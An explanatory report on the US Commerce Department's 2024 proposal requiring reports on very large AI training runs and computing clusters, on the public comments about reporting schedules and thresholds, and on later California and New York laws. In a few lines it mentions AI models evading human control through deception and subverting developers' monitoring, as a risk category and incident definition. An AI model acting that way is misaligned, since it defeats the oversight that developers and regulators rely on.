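# Public comments on the 2024 US proposal to require reports on advanced AI models and computing clusters

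## What the Commerce Department proposed and who commented

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that train very large artificial intelligence (AI) models or acquire very large computing clusters. A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by fast networking so that they can work on one training run. BIS runs US export controls and surveys the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces with equipment and services. It drafted the AI rule as an extension of those surveys. Trade associations, think tanks and AI safety groups submitted comments by the 11 October 2024 deadline. They disagreed about how often companies should report, what should trigger a report, what it should contain and how the government should protect it. BIS never issued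 a final rule.

The agency based its authority to require the information on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President obtain information from industry for national defense. President Biden instructed the agency to use that authority on AI in Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

BIS published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on 11 September and restated the relevant part of the order there. In section 4.2(a)(i), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information, on an ongoing basis, from companies that were developing potential "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. Under section 4.2(a)(ii), any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster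 would have to report this, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. Section 4.2(b) left Commerce to update the technical conditions that decide which models and clusters count.

To count as a dual-use foundation model, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also show, or be easily modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. BIS gave three examples of such tasks in the proposed rule: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.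 A model that meets these criteria is still covered if its developer adds safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capabilities.

### From a survey to a standing duty

BIS began collecting information well before it proposed a rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The White House announced that month that Commerce had started using its DPA powers to collect such information. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) concluded that the announcement must have referred to the survey. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It did not say there or in the Federal Register how many companies received the survey.

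Some of the survey's contents can be inferred from the comment by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which asked BIS to revise particular questions. BIS evidently collected scores on a set of general performance benchmarks and asked about evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It also seems to have asked when a company would "pause" development or deployment, and what part outside evaluators played in the company's decisions. SIIA thought both of these questions were badly framed. It argued that companies more often ask whether the right safeguards are in place than whether to pause, and that outside evaluators are seldom in a position to judge whether a model is fit to deploy.

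Biden's order called for information on an ongoing basis, which a single survey could not provide. BIS therefore proposed adding section 702.7 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which already contained the rules for its industrial surveys. Most of those surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, usually because the Defense Department or another agency wants to know how an industry is doing. The AI section would have required companies to report every quarter, without being asked, for as long as they met the conditions. Companies that had fully answered the January survey would have had to report only additions, updates and changes.

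BIS justified the reporting requirement on grounds of defense supply. It wrote that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need dual-use foundation models to stay internationally competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, in order to decide whether to stimulate development. BIS wanted details of testing because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and details of cybersecurity because a hostile actor might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on. It also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors who might use the models to develop weapons. BIS thus aimed both to promote the industry and to guard against its products, which helps to explain why organizations with little else in common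 could support the proposal.

### The reporting procedure

The process would start with an email. Anyone within the rule's reach who engaged in an "applicable activity", or planned to do so within six months, would write to a dedicated BIS address each quarter. BIS defined two applicable activities:

- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum performance above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

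Whether a company had to send the email would depend only on these numbers. The longer definition of a dual-use foundation model would matter only afterwards, when BIS asked its questions. BIS set aside models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which have a lower threshold under the order, for a separate survey.

Notifications would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each would cover activities planned for the following six months. Because these periods overlap, a company that planned far enough ahead would include the same training run in two notifications. Notifications would be sent by email and could be short. Steptoe, a law firm that advised clients on the proposal, read it as allowing a fairly general notification in no fixed format.

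The company would provide the substantive information in the next step, by answering questions from BIS. It would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found a notification or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit, and BIS could keep sending the filing back until it was complete. If the answers were complete but unclear, BIS could ask clarifying questions, with seven days for each reply. The proposed text allowed a company to request more time only for these clarifications. BIS set no deadline for itself at any stage.

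The proposed deadlines would allow one round of reporting to last almost until the next. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a company notified BIS on 15 April of a training run planned for August. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the company would have until 31 May to answer. If BIS returned the answers as incomplete on 10 June, the company would have until 24 June to resubmit them. If BIS then asked a clarifying question on 1 July, the company would have to answer by 8 July, a week before its next quarterly notification was due. A company with straightforward answers would finish much sooner.

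For each of the seven quarters after the one covered by its last notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to affirm by email that it had no applicable activities. It could then stop writing until it had a new activity to report. For example, a company that sent its last notification on 15 October 2025 would have sent its final affirmation on 15 July 2027.

BIS described this procedure in both the explanatory preamble and the draft regulation, but the two versions differ. According to the preamble, companies would report activities that had occurred during the quarter as well as those planned for the next six months. The draft regulation applies to anyone who "engages in, or plans" an applicable activity, but it requires notifications to identify only planned activities. If the company in the example finished its run in September and planned no others, it would report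 the run on 15 October under the preamble's version, but under the draft regulation it could argue that it had nothing to identify.

The preamble and the draft regulation also differ on what a company must affirm: the preamble says that nothing has changed since its last report, while the regulation says that it has no applicable activities. These mean different things for the owner of a large cluster that keeps running. Biden's order covers anyone who possesses such a cluster, whereas the draft regulation uses the phrase "coming into possession", which sounds like a single event. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) both asked BIS to clarify what the owner of a cluster it had already reported would have to file, and SIIA raised the same point about models and clusters in continuous use. A final rule would have needed to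 settle whether a cloud company had to report such a cluster once or keep reporting it.

### What BIS would ask

The draft regulation contains no questionnaire. BIS would prescribe the form of the answers in instructions to each company, and its questions would have to address four topics:

1. ongoing or planned activities to train, develop or produce dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections for the training process;
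2. the ownership and possession of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which whoever holds them can run), and the measures that protect them;
3. the results of relevant red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a model's dangerous capabilities, flaws and vulnerabilities, together with the steps the company has taken to meet safety objectives;
4. other information about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

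The wording of the preamble suggests that BIS itself added the catch-all topic at the end of this list, although BIS attributed all four topics there to Executive Order 14110. The sentence that introduces the topics ends after red-team testing, the catch-all follows as a separate item, and a few lines later BIS refers to "obligations 1–3". The catch-all is broad, since almost anything a developer does could be relevant to safety or national security.

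The four topics on the list do not include computing clusters, although the order requires cluster owners to report location and computing power. BIS could still have asked about clusters, because it wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" the four topics. But a company that owned a cluster and trained no models of its own could not have learned from the regulation what it would have to disclose.

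### Who would have to report

The duty would fall on every "covered U.S. person". The term includes US citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they are, any individual located in the United States, and any entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches. BIS wrote that academic institutions and research centers could count as companies. Steptoe noted that BIS mentioned foreign branches but not subsidiaries, and inferred that a US company's separately incorporated subsidiaries abroad were probably outside the rule. The firm also described the definition as including entities located in the United States, but the draft regulation's clause about location covers only individuals, so a foreign corporation with an American office might not have had to report.

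The proposed rule covered individuals, which looks odd because it concerned training runs that cost many millions of dollars. At least one commenter worried about their inclusion. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked what an American programmer would have to report to BIS after contributing, in spare time, to a large open-source AI project that later crossed the threshold. The programmer might not know who had started the project, where that person lived or what the other contributors planned to do next. BIS had written the rule with a company in mind, one that knows its own plans and controls its own models, and the draft regulation does not explain how the rule would work for anyone else.

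When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The low end is plausible for models, since BIS noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The range is surprisingly wide, though, given that the agency had sent the industry a mandatory survey less than eight months before. BIS may have been protecting the survey answers, which it had to keep confidential, or it may not have known who owned which clusters. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, though it could limit the growth by revising the thresholds. It estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work, a figure that the trade associations disputed.

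A company that ignored the rule would have risked a legal order to produce the information, and potentially a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown. These are the existing penalties for BIS's industrial surveys, and the fine would be trivial for a company able to afford a reportable cluster. The rule would have required only disclosure. Steptoe pointed out that it would not have let BIS make anyone test a model, secure it or delay its release. Both firms still advised clients to think beyond the reporting itself, because the government would use the answers to make later policy, which Mayer Brown thought might include further licensing controls on AI.

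### What a comment does

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, anyone may send written comments, and the agency considers them before it issues a final rule with a statement of its reasons. A single well-argued letter can matter more than a thousand identical ones, because courts expect the agency to respond to significant objections and may strike down a rule if it does not.

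Section 709 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4559) exempts rules made under the act from the general rulemaking provisions (5 U.S.C. 551 to 559) and replaces them with a shorter set of duties. The agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for public comment, consider all comments received in that period, and include written responses to them when it publishes the final regulation. An official may skip the advance comment period only for a temporary regulation, and only after finding that urgent and compelling circumstances make advance comment impracticable. BIS did not claim such urgency and allowed the minimum of 30 days.

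Read literally, the duty to respond is stricter than the usual one because Congress made no exception for minor comments. It dates from 1992, when Congress rewrote the section. Before then, an agency issuing a rule under the DPA had to state either that it had consulted industry representatives, including trade associations, and considered their recommendations, or that special circumstances had made this impracticable. The old text included no similar requirement for think tanks or campaign groups. The current text formally entitles a youth organization to a response on the same terms as the Chamber of Commerce.

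That claim holds only if there is a final regulation, because an agency publishes its responses to comments as part of it. BIS never published one, so it never had to say which arguments it accepted, and there is no official reply to the comments. They are evidence of what the commenters wanted in October 2024.

BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal, but especially on the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of the data, and the thresholds. Many commenters organized their letters under those headings, which partly explains why the debate was much more about timing and numbers than about whether the government should collect the information at all.

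### The commenters

The table below lists twelve comments from docket BIS-2024-0047 that the commenters published or summarized on their own websites. This sample favors organizations that regularly publicize their policy positions. It includes no developer of the largest models, chip maker or major cloud company under its own name. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also posted a comment on the docket, but the companies most likely to cross the thresholds are represented only through trade associations. BIS allowed commenters to mark passages as confidential if they also filed a public version, so fear of exposing business secrets need not have kept these companies from commenting.

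The comments from the three trade associations are best read as one. All three objected to quarterly reports. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the reports to be exempt from public records requests, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. All three also divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours among 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours each, too low. The Chamber had at least surveyed its members on this point, though it published no figures from them. The associations' agreement shows that the industry had a settled position, but it adds little evidence that the position was right.

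Two commenters were particularly concerned about open-source development, in which people share models and code freely and often build them together. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) welcomed the collection of data about the industry, but warned that a requirement to report who "owns" a model would discourage projects that have no clear owner. Mozilla praised BIS in its filing for its willingness to consult, but in a blog post ten days after the deadline, Mozilla (2024) complained that the proposal did not adequately take the needs of the open-source community into account.

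The remaining seven commenters work on AI safety or AI policy, and they hoped for different things from the proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) had the most far-reaching hope, that the information might help the government to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", a purpose that BIS had not claimed. Writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Chaudhry (2024) called the rule a promising first step in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* and asked for much more. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* is closer to BIS's own reasoning. The group argued that the armed forces would adopt AI with confidence only if they knew it to be reliable, and it praised the rule as narrow and undemanding.

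The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but warned against expecting too much of it. The group argued that companies under commercial pressure might still release models without sufficient testing, and that only required safety measures or clearer liability would change that.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the proposal "thoughtfully limited in scope". METR's experience gives weight to that judgment. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before release, and had advised several leading developers on their safety policies. But METR also had a stake in the outcome, since its own test suite was among the measures it suggested that BIS ask about. Palisade Research and the Institute for AI Policy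 and Strategy (IAPS), in IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, spent less time on the merits of the rule and focused on what they would add to it.

| Commenter | Nature, members or mission | Overall stance |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | General business federation | Accepts reporting once a year; wants clearer guidance and confidentiality |
| CCIA | Trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies; members employ nearly half a million people | Accepts the aim; wants a narrower and less frequent duty |
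| SIIA | Trade association for the information business, with nearly 400 member companies | Supports the aims of the order; considers the proposed duty too burdensome |
| Center for Data Innovation | Think tank on data and technology policy, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Favors collecting data; objects to the choice of trigger and the effect on open-source projects |
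| Mozilla | Nonprofit foundation with a corporate subsidiary; promotes an open internet | Neither endorses nor opposes the rule outright; wants clarity for open-source developers |
| Chaudhry, for FLI | Nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI | Supportive; wants the rule expanded |
| MIRI | Research nonprofit in Berkeley, founded in 2000, concerned with AI that may surpass human intelligence | Supportive; wants robust requirements that BIS keeps up to date |
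| METR | Research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Supportive; proposes limited changes |
| Palisade Research | Research nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities | Supportive; proposes five additions |
| IAPS | Think tank on AI policy | Constructive; wants a larger role for outside parties |
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | Advocacy group on AI safety legislation | Supportive; urges Congress to authorize the requirements explicitly |
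| Encode Justice | Youth movement for safe and equitable AI | Strongly supportive, with adjustments |

None of the twelve asked BIS to withdraw the proposal. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the least enthusiastic of them, objected only to the frequency of the reports and the vagueness of the instructions. The trade associations may have expected a rule regardless and thought that asking for fewer reports was more likely to succeed than opposing the rule outright, so their restraint in October 2024 is weak evidence that they approved of mandatory reporting.

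## How often companies should report

Commenters preferred schedules ranging from quarterly to annual reports. Most discussed only the interval between notifications, but BIS would also have required companies to report activities planned for the next six months and to answer its questions within 30 days. Changing one of these periods affects what the others achieve.

If companies notified BIS every six months, each notification would cover the period until the next one, so BIS would still learn in advance of any training run planned early enough. An annual schedule would leave a gap. Suppose a company notified BIS on 15 April of its plans up to 15 October and filed its next notification a year later. If it decided in August on a run that began in November and ended in February, neither notification would include the run, because the draft regulation covers only planned activities. An annual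 schedule would therefore need a twelve-month planning horizon, or a duty to report completed runs as well.

None of the trade associations that suggested annual reports addressed this gap. MIRI called the quarterly schedule "generally appropriate" and wrote that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It did not explain the six-month limit, but the length of the horizon supports it.

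Twelve-month plans would contain more guesswork than six-month plans, and BIS would have to treat them as less reliable. MIRI conceded that rapid progress makes it hard for developers to know everything they will do in the next six months. Planning is also hard for cloud companies because their need for new clusters depends on their customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the teams that forecast customers' computing needs among those that would have to contribute to each report.

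### The case for fewer reports

The Chamber asked for annual reports and argued that BIS had not justified quarterly ones. CCIA and SIIA asked for semi-annual or annual reports. BIS had briefly argued in the Federal Register that quarterly notifications would keep the government's information on the safety and security of large models and clusters up to date, and that fixed dates would help companies plan.

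How often companies should report depends on which of BIS's aims the reports serve. An annual survey would probably be enough to track how many companies can build dual-use foundation models, because that number changes slowly. The Chamber's objection is much weaker for information about dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity weaknesses, which can be out of date within weeks.

CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer BIS's questions, which would fit badly with quarterly notifications. If a company notified BIS on 15 April and BIS sent questions after 16 May, the answers would be due after the next notification on 15 July. Notifications every six months would leave ample time, so CCIA's two requests make more sense together. The draft regulation let companies ask for extra time only on clarifications, and BIS could have met part of the concern more simply by allowing this for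 first answers too.

CCIA added that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, which would have to review a lot of information quickly. SIIA similarly feared that the volume of data would overwhelm the agency and make the data less valuable to it. But with at most 15 companies reporting, BIS would receive no more than 60 sets of answers a year. BIS would also write the questions, so if the volume proved too great, it could ask for less information without making the reports less frequent.

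SIIA's warning about start-ups is harder to accept. Few start-ups could afford a training run or a cluster above the thresholds, and those that could would also have the money to pay staff to answer a questionnaire.

### The 5,000-hour estimate

The associations' main argument was the burden on companies. They divided BIS's total of 5,000 hours a year among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. That is about 83 hours a quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours a year, or 250 a quarter.

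The Chamber described 333 hours as the "maximum" that BIS expected a company to spend, and CCIA called it an average. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report. If its total of 5,000 hours is fixed, 333 hours is the minimum, because fewer companies would each have a larger share, and it is the average only if exactly 15 companies report. But BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5,000, and it may have multiplied an estimate of about 333 hours per company by 15. In that case, fewer companies would mean a smaller total, and 333 would be BIS's guess for a typical respondent.

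The associations published no figures of their own to show that the estimated reporting time was too low. SIIA cited only its members' experience, and CCIA cited only "industry experience". This is a serious weakness, because companies that had answered BIS's mandatory survey in January 2024 knew how long it had taken, and an association could have collected those numbers and published the range without naming the companies.

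The Chamber explained why the work might take longer than BIS expected. A company would need contributions from its lawyers and from the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build its models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast demand. Much of the time would go into coordinating these people, which the company would have to do for every report, even if little had changed. This is the best argument for a longer interval, since reporting annually instead of quarterly would avoid three of the four rounds of coordination each year.

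Reporting annually instead of quarterly would probably not save companies three quarters of the hours. A company's first report would take the most work, and later ones could build on it. An annual report would still have to cover a year's worth of training runs and tests, and staff might find these harder to reconstruct months later.

The Center for AI Policy argued that the cost of compliance was minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running computing clusters. A rough calculation supports this. If an hour of staff time cost $500, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year would cost $2.5 million, or about $167,000 for each of 15 companies. If BIS had underestimated the hours tenfold, each company would pay about $1.7 million, still a small sum for a company that trains models on this scale.

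But the comparison addresses only the complaint about money. The Chamber also mentioned the time of "many technical experts", and a company may have few people who can explain the results of a test for dangerous capabilities. Writing reports would leave them less time for testing. A low cost also does not show that quarterly information is worth having. That depends on whether BIS would have done anything with it in July that it could not have done the following April.

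### Clusters that stay in use

CCIA asked for a more modest change. If nothing had changed since a company reported a model or cluster, the company could affirm that the model or cluster was still in operation instead of reporting the details again. This would have reduced the burden with almost no downside for BIS.

BIS seems to have intended something like this, since it wrote in the preamble that companies with nothing new to report could make "a simple notification to that effect". But the draft regulation had an affirmation instead, which the owner of a running cluster might hesitate to sign. BIS could have solved the problem by putting the simple notification in the regulation itself. A company that owned one stable cluster and trained no large models would then have had to send BIS only four short emails a year.

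But operators of large clusters often add machines, replace chips and upgrade networks. MIRI wanted BIS to ask about planned expansions and each cluster's chip types and power use. If every new rack of machines counted as a change, CCIA's shortcut would hardly ever apply. BIS would have needed to set a threshold for reporting changes, such as a 10 percent increase in computing power, but neither BIS nor CCIA suggested one.

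### Events between notifications

The safety groups thought three months could be too long. Suppose that on 16 April 2025, the day after a notification date, a developer discovered that its newest model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The next notification would be due on 15 July, 90 days later. If BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would be due on 14 August, 120 days after the discovery. CCIA's longer response time would move that date to 13 September. Under the Chamber's annual schedule, the developer would not have to notify BIS until April 2026.

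This is close to the worst case for each schedule. An event is equally likely to happen early or late in a reporting interval, so the average wait for the next notification would be about six weeks on a quarterly schedule, three months on a semi-annual one and six months on an annual one.

The developer's July email would probably not mention the discovery. Companies report test results only when BIS asks about them, and the draft regulation provides for questions only after a company has notified BIS of an applicable activity. If the developer had finished its training run and planned no others, it could affirm that it had no applicable activities, and the regulation would not then provide for any questions. BIS could still send a separate mandatory survey, as it did in January 2024, but it would need a reason, such as a tip from an employee.

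A whole training run could also fall between two notifications. The Future of Life Institute calculated in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), the full version of Chaudhry's comment, that a cluster performing 10^20 operations per second could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 11 days (more precisely, 11.6). Real training runs do not reach a cluster's theoretical maximum, but at 40 percent of it the run would still take only 29 days. A company that decided on such a run in late April could finish it before 15 July and would never have to identify it under the draft regulation. MIRI worried that developers might exploit this by starting risky runs just after reporting.

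Five commenters proposed ways to close these gaps. Three wanted event-triggered reports, which a company would have to file within days of a specified event. The other two wanted BIS to be able to ask for information outside the regular schedule.

| Commenter | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | A major capability improvement with imminent implications for national defense | Within 5 days |
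| Future of Life Institute | Discovery of a dual-use capability that the company could not reasonably have expected from its planned activities | Within one week, and again in the next quarterly report |
| MIRI | A significant unanticipated development, or a departure from the plans the company reported | Promptly, for example within one business week |
| IAPS | A request from BIS, meant to capture sudden breakthroughs | Outside the quarterly schedule |
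| Encode Justice | A request from BIS around a large training run or a public release | In the two weeks before or after the run, or the two weeks before the release |

The three fixed deadlines are almost the same. For a discovery on Wednesday 16 April 2025, Palisade's would fall on 21 April and the other two on 23 April. This difference matters less than how a company would know that the time limit had started to run.

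MIRI gave the clearest example. It said a company should tell BIS within a business week if it unexpectedly decides to train a model above the reporting threshold and its last notification did not mention the run. A company would almost certainly know whether it had made such a decision. It is harder to judge whether a capability must be reported. Palisade's wording lets the company decide whether an improvement is "major" and its implications "imminent", and a company that dislikes reporting will interpret both words narrowly. FLI's definition depends on what the company could reasonably have expected. A developer that fully expected its next model to be dangerous would therefore have nothing unforeseen to report, while a less perceptive competitor would have to report the same capability.

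A list of specific test results that trigger a report would be easier to apply. For instance, BIS could have required a report whenever a model first passed a named test of its ability to help with biological weapons. Such a list would miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, so the rule would also need a more general duty to report.

MIRI also proposed making the regular interval proportional to the typical length of large training runs. If these runs shortened from three months to one, notifications would become monthly. This would track the pace of development better than a fixed calendar, but MIRI expected that it might stop working. Developers can improve a model substantially after its main training run, or by letting it use more computing power when it answers, and these improvements don't necessarily change the length of the run. BIS would also have had to amend the regulation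 each time it changed the interval, because the draft specified the four notification dates.

### Encode Justice's nine-day example

Encode Justice considered quarterly reports generally adequate but cited a recent case to show why BIS might need to ask for more. It wrote that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new dual-use foundation model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. The group said BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months.

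Encode did not name the model, but it cited a Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI, which it dated October 2023. The details point to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the date Encode gave must be wrong. The Washington Post had reported on the same launch that summer. In the Sun Journal's version of the story, three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressed to rush through a new testing protocol in time for the launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the Post put the testing at one week. In Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners on safety.

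The Post's account therefore supports Encode's claim that the testing was hurried, though it gives a slightly different number of days. It less strongly supports the claim that the team later found the model unsafe, which is the more serious allegation and would have mattered most to BIS.

Encode's estimate of the delay is reasonable. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. Had the proposed rule been in force, the next notification would have been due about two months later, on 15 July, and the test results would have followed in August at the earliest. But the rule would probably not have covered GPT-4o, in which case more frequent reports would have made no difference. According to BIS, hardly any model in use in September 2024 exceeded the threshold, and GPT-4o was by then one of the most widely used.

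Encode's remedy would also work only if companies had to give BIS advance notice of releases and answer its questions much faster. BIS could not use the two weeks before a release without knowing the release date, which the draft regulation did not require companies to disclose. The draft also gave companies 30 days to answer questions, so a company that received them two weeks before a release would not have to answer until after the model was public.

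The regular reporting interval matters less if companies must also file event-triggered reports. A company that reported every six months but disclosed serious discoveries within a week would give BIS urgent information far sooner than one that reported quarterly and had no duty to report in between. The company would also have fewer reports to coordinate. The three trade associations did not propose this seemingly obvious compromise between the two camps, and FLI, MIRI and Encode all wanted the additional reports on top of quarterly ones.

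### The schedules in California and New York

Two states have since adopted laws that combine regular and event-triggered reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report serious incidents to the state, and respect whistleblower protections. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described it as the first law of its kind in the country and a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

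New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a substantially amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to the California law, and both now apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. In New York, such a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident and up to $3 million for a repeat failure.

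By default, both laws use the three-month interval that the trade associations opposed in 2024. Large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the use of their models within the company. In California the developer may specify "another reasonable schedule", according to the statute as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. In New York the developer may request a different schedule, but the state office has to agree. A company in California could therefore switch to the semi-annual reports that CCIA and SIIA wanted from BIS, as long as that schedule was reasonable.

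The summaries also require much less work than BIS's questionnaire. A company writes them from assessments it has already made, and it does not have to report its training plans or computing clusters. Few companies have to write them so far. As of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only large frontier developer publicly known to fall under SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The state laws show that legislators accepted a three-month interval for short summaries from a few companies, but they give little evidence of whether it would have suited the longer reports that BIS had in mind.

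California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) counted the shorter deadline among the legislators' main gains in the negotiations. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

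New York's deadline is shorter than any of the three that commenters proposed to BIS, and California's is longer than all of them. A developer that discovered an incident on 16 April would have to report it by 19 April in New York and by 1 May in California. New York's reference to reasonable belief also prevents a company from postponing its report by continuing to investigate, a problem that the commenters left unresolved.

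The events that start the clock are much narrower than the ones the commenters had in mind. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's definition is nearly the same:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
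- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. The developer in the earlier example, whose model could help a novice make a pathogen, would not have to file an incident report in either state after discovering this. The finding might appear in its next quarterly summary, or in the transparency report it must publish by the time it releases the model. Neither state requires developers to tell the government of such a discovery within days, as FLI and Palisade wanted.

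The state laws come closer to what Encode wanted for new releases, although developers may publish the transparency report on the day of release, which leaves no time for questions beforehand. Both laws also require large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year. The timetable therefore depends on the kind of information. It is annual for policies that change slowly, quarterly for risk assessments, and immediate or nearly so for releases and incidents. BIS had put almost everything on a single quarterly cycle, and most commenters argued about how long that cycle should be.

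Each state office may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident reports if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. The proposed BIS rule would not have qualified because it did not require companies to report incidents. Congress could also override the state laws entirely. Wiley wrote in April 2026 that the RAISE Act was in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to promote a comprehensive federal law in place of differing state ones. Congress had not enacted such a law at that point, and both states' deadlines remained in place.

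## Which models and clusters should trigger a report

The reporting schedule would have applied only to companies that crossed one of two technical thresholds. BIS took the main numbers from Executive Order 14110, and most commenters accepted them for the time being. The Center for Data Innovation objected to using computing power as the trigger at all. The trade associations asked how to measure computing power, and the safety groups worried about how quickly the numbers would go out of date.

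### What the draft regulation would have covered

Under the proposal in the Federal Register, "any AI model training run" using more than 10^26 computational operations would trigger a report. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. BIS counted a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Most of the computation in neural networks consists of multiply-accumulates, so a company that counted each one as a single operation would get about half the correct total.

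BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data, and fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model afterwards. CCIA thought the definition was unclear and wanted BIS to list the activities that companies need not report.

A more serious problem is that the draft applied its threshold to training runs, whereas the order applied its threshold to models. Section 4.2(b), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer spends 8 x 10^25 operations on pre-training and later another 4 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total is 1.2 x 10^26 operations, so the model meets the order's condition. Under the draft, the developer could argue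 that it had conducted two runs, both below the threshold. BIS treated "training" and "training run" as the same thing, which doesn't settle whether the two runs should be added together. BIS could have settled this with one sentence saying that all training of the same model counts together.

The words "any AI model" also made the trigger broader than BIS seems to have intended, since the preamble refers only to training runs for dual-use foundation models. A company that trained an enormous weather model would have had to notify BIS, which would then have sent it questions about dual-use foundation models even if it had none. This would have wasted some time but done little harm.

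BIS's questions could also have covered models below the threshold. Once a company had notified BIS of one applicable activity, BIS could have asked about all its dual-use foundation models, and their definition sets no minimum computing power. A developer with one model at 2 x 10^26 operations and five at 5 x 10^25 might have had to answer questions about all six. The threshold therefore mattered most for developers that had no model above it and no reportable cluster.

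### The cluster threshold in chips

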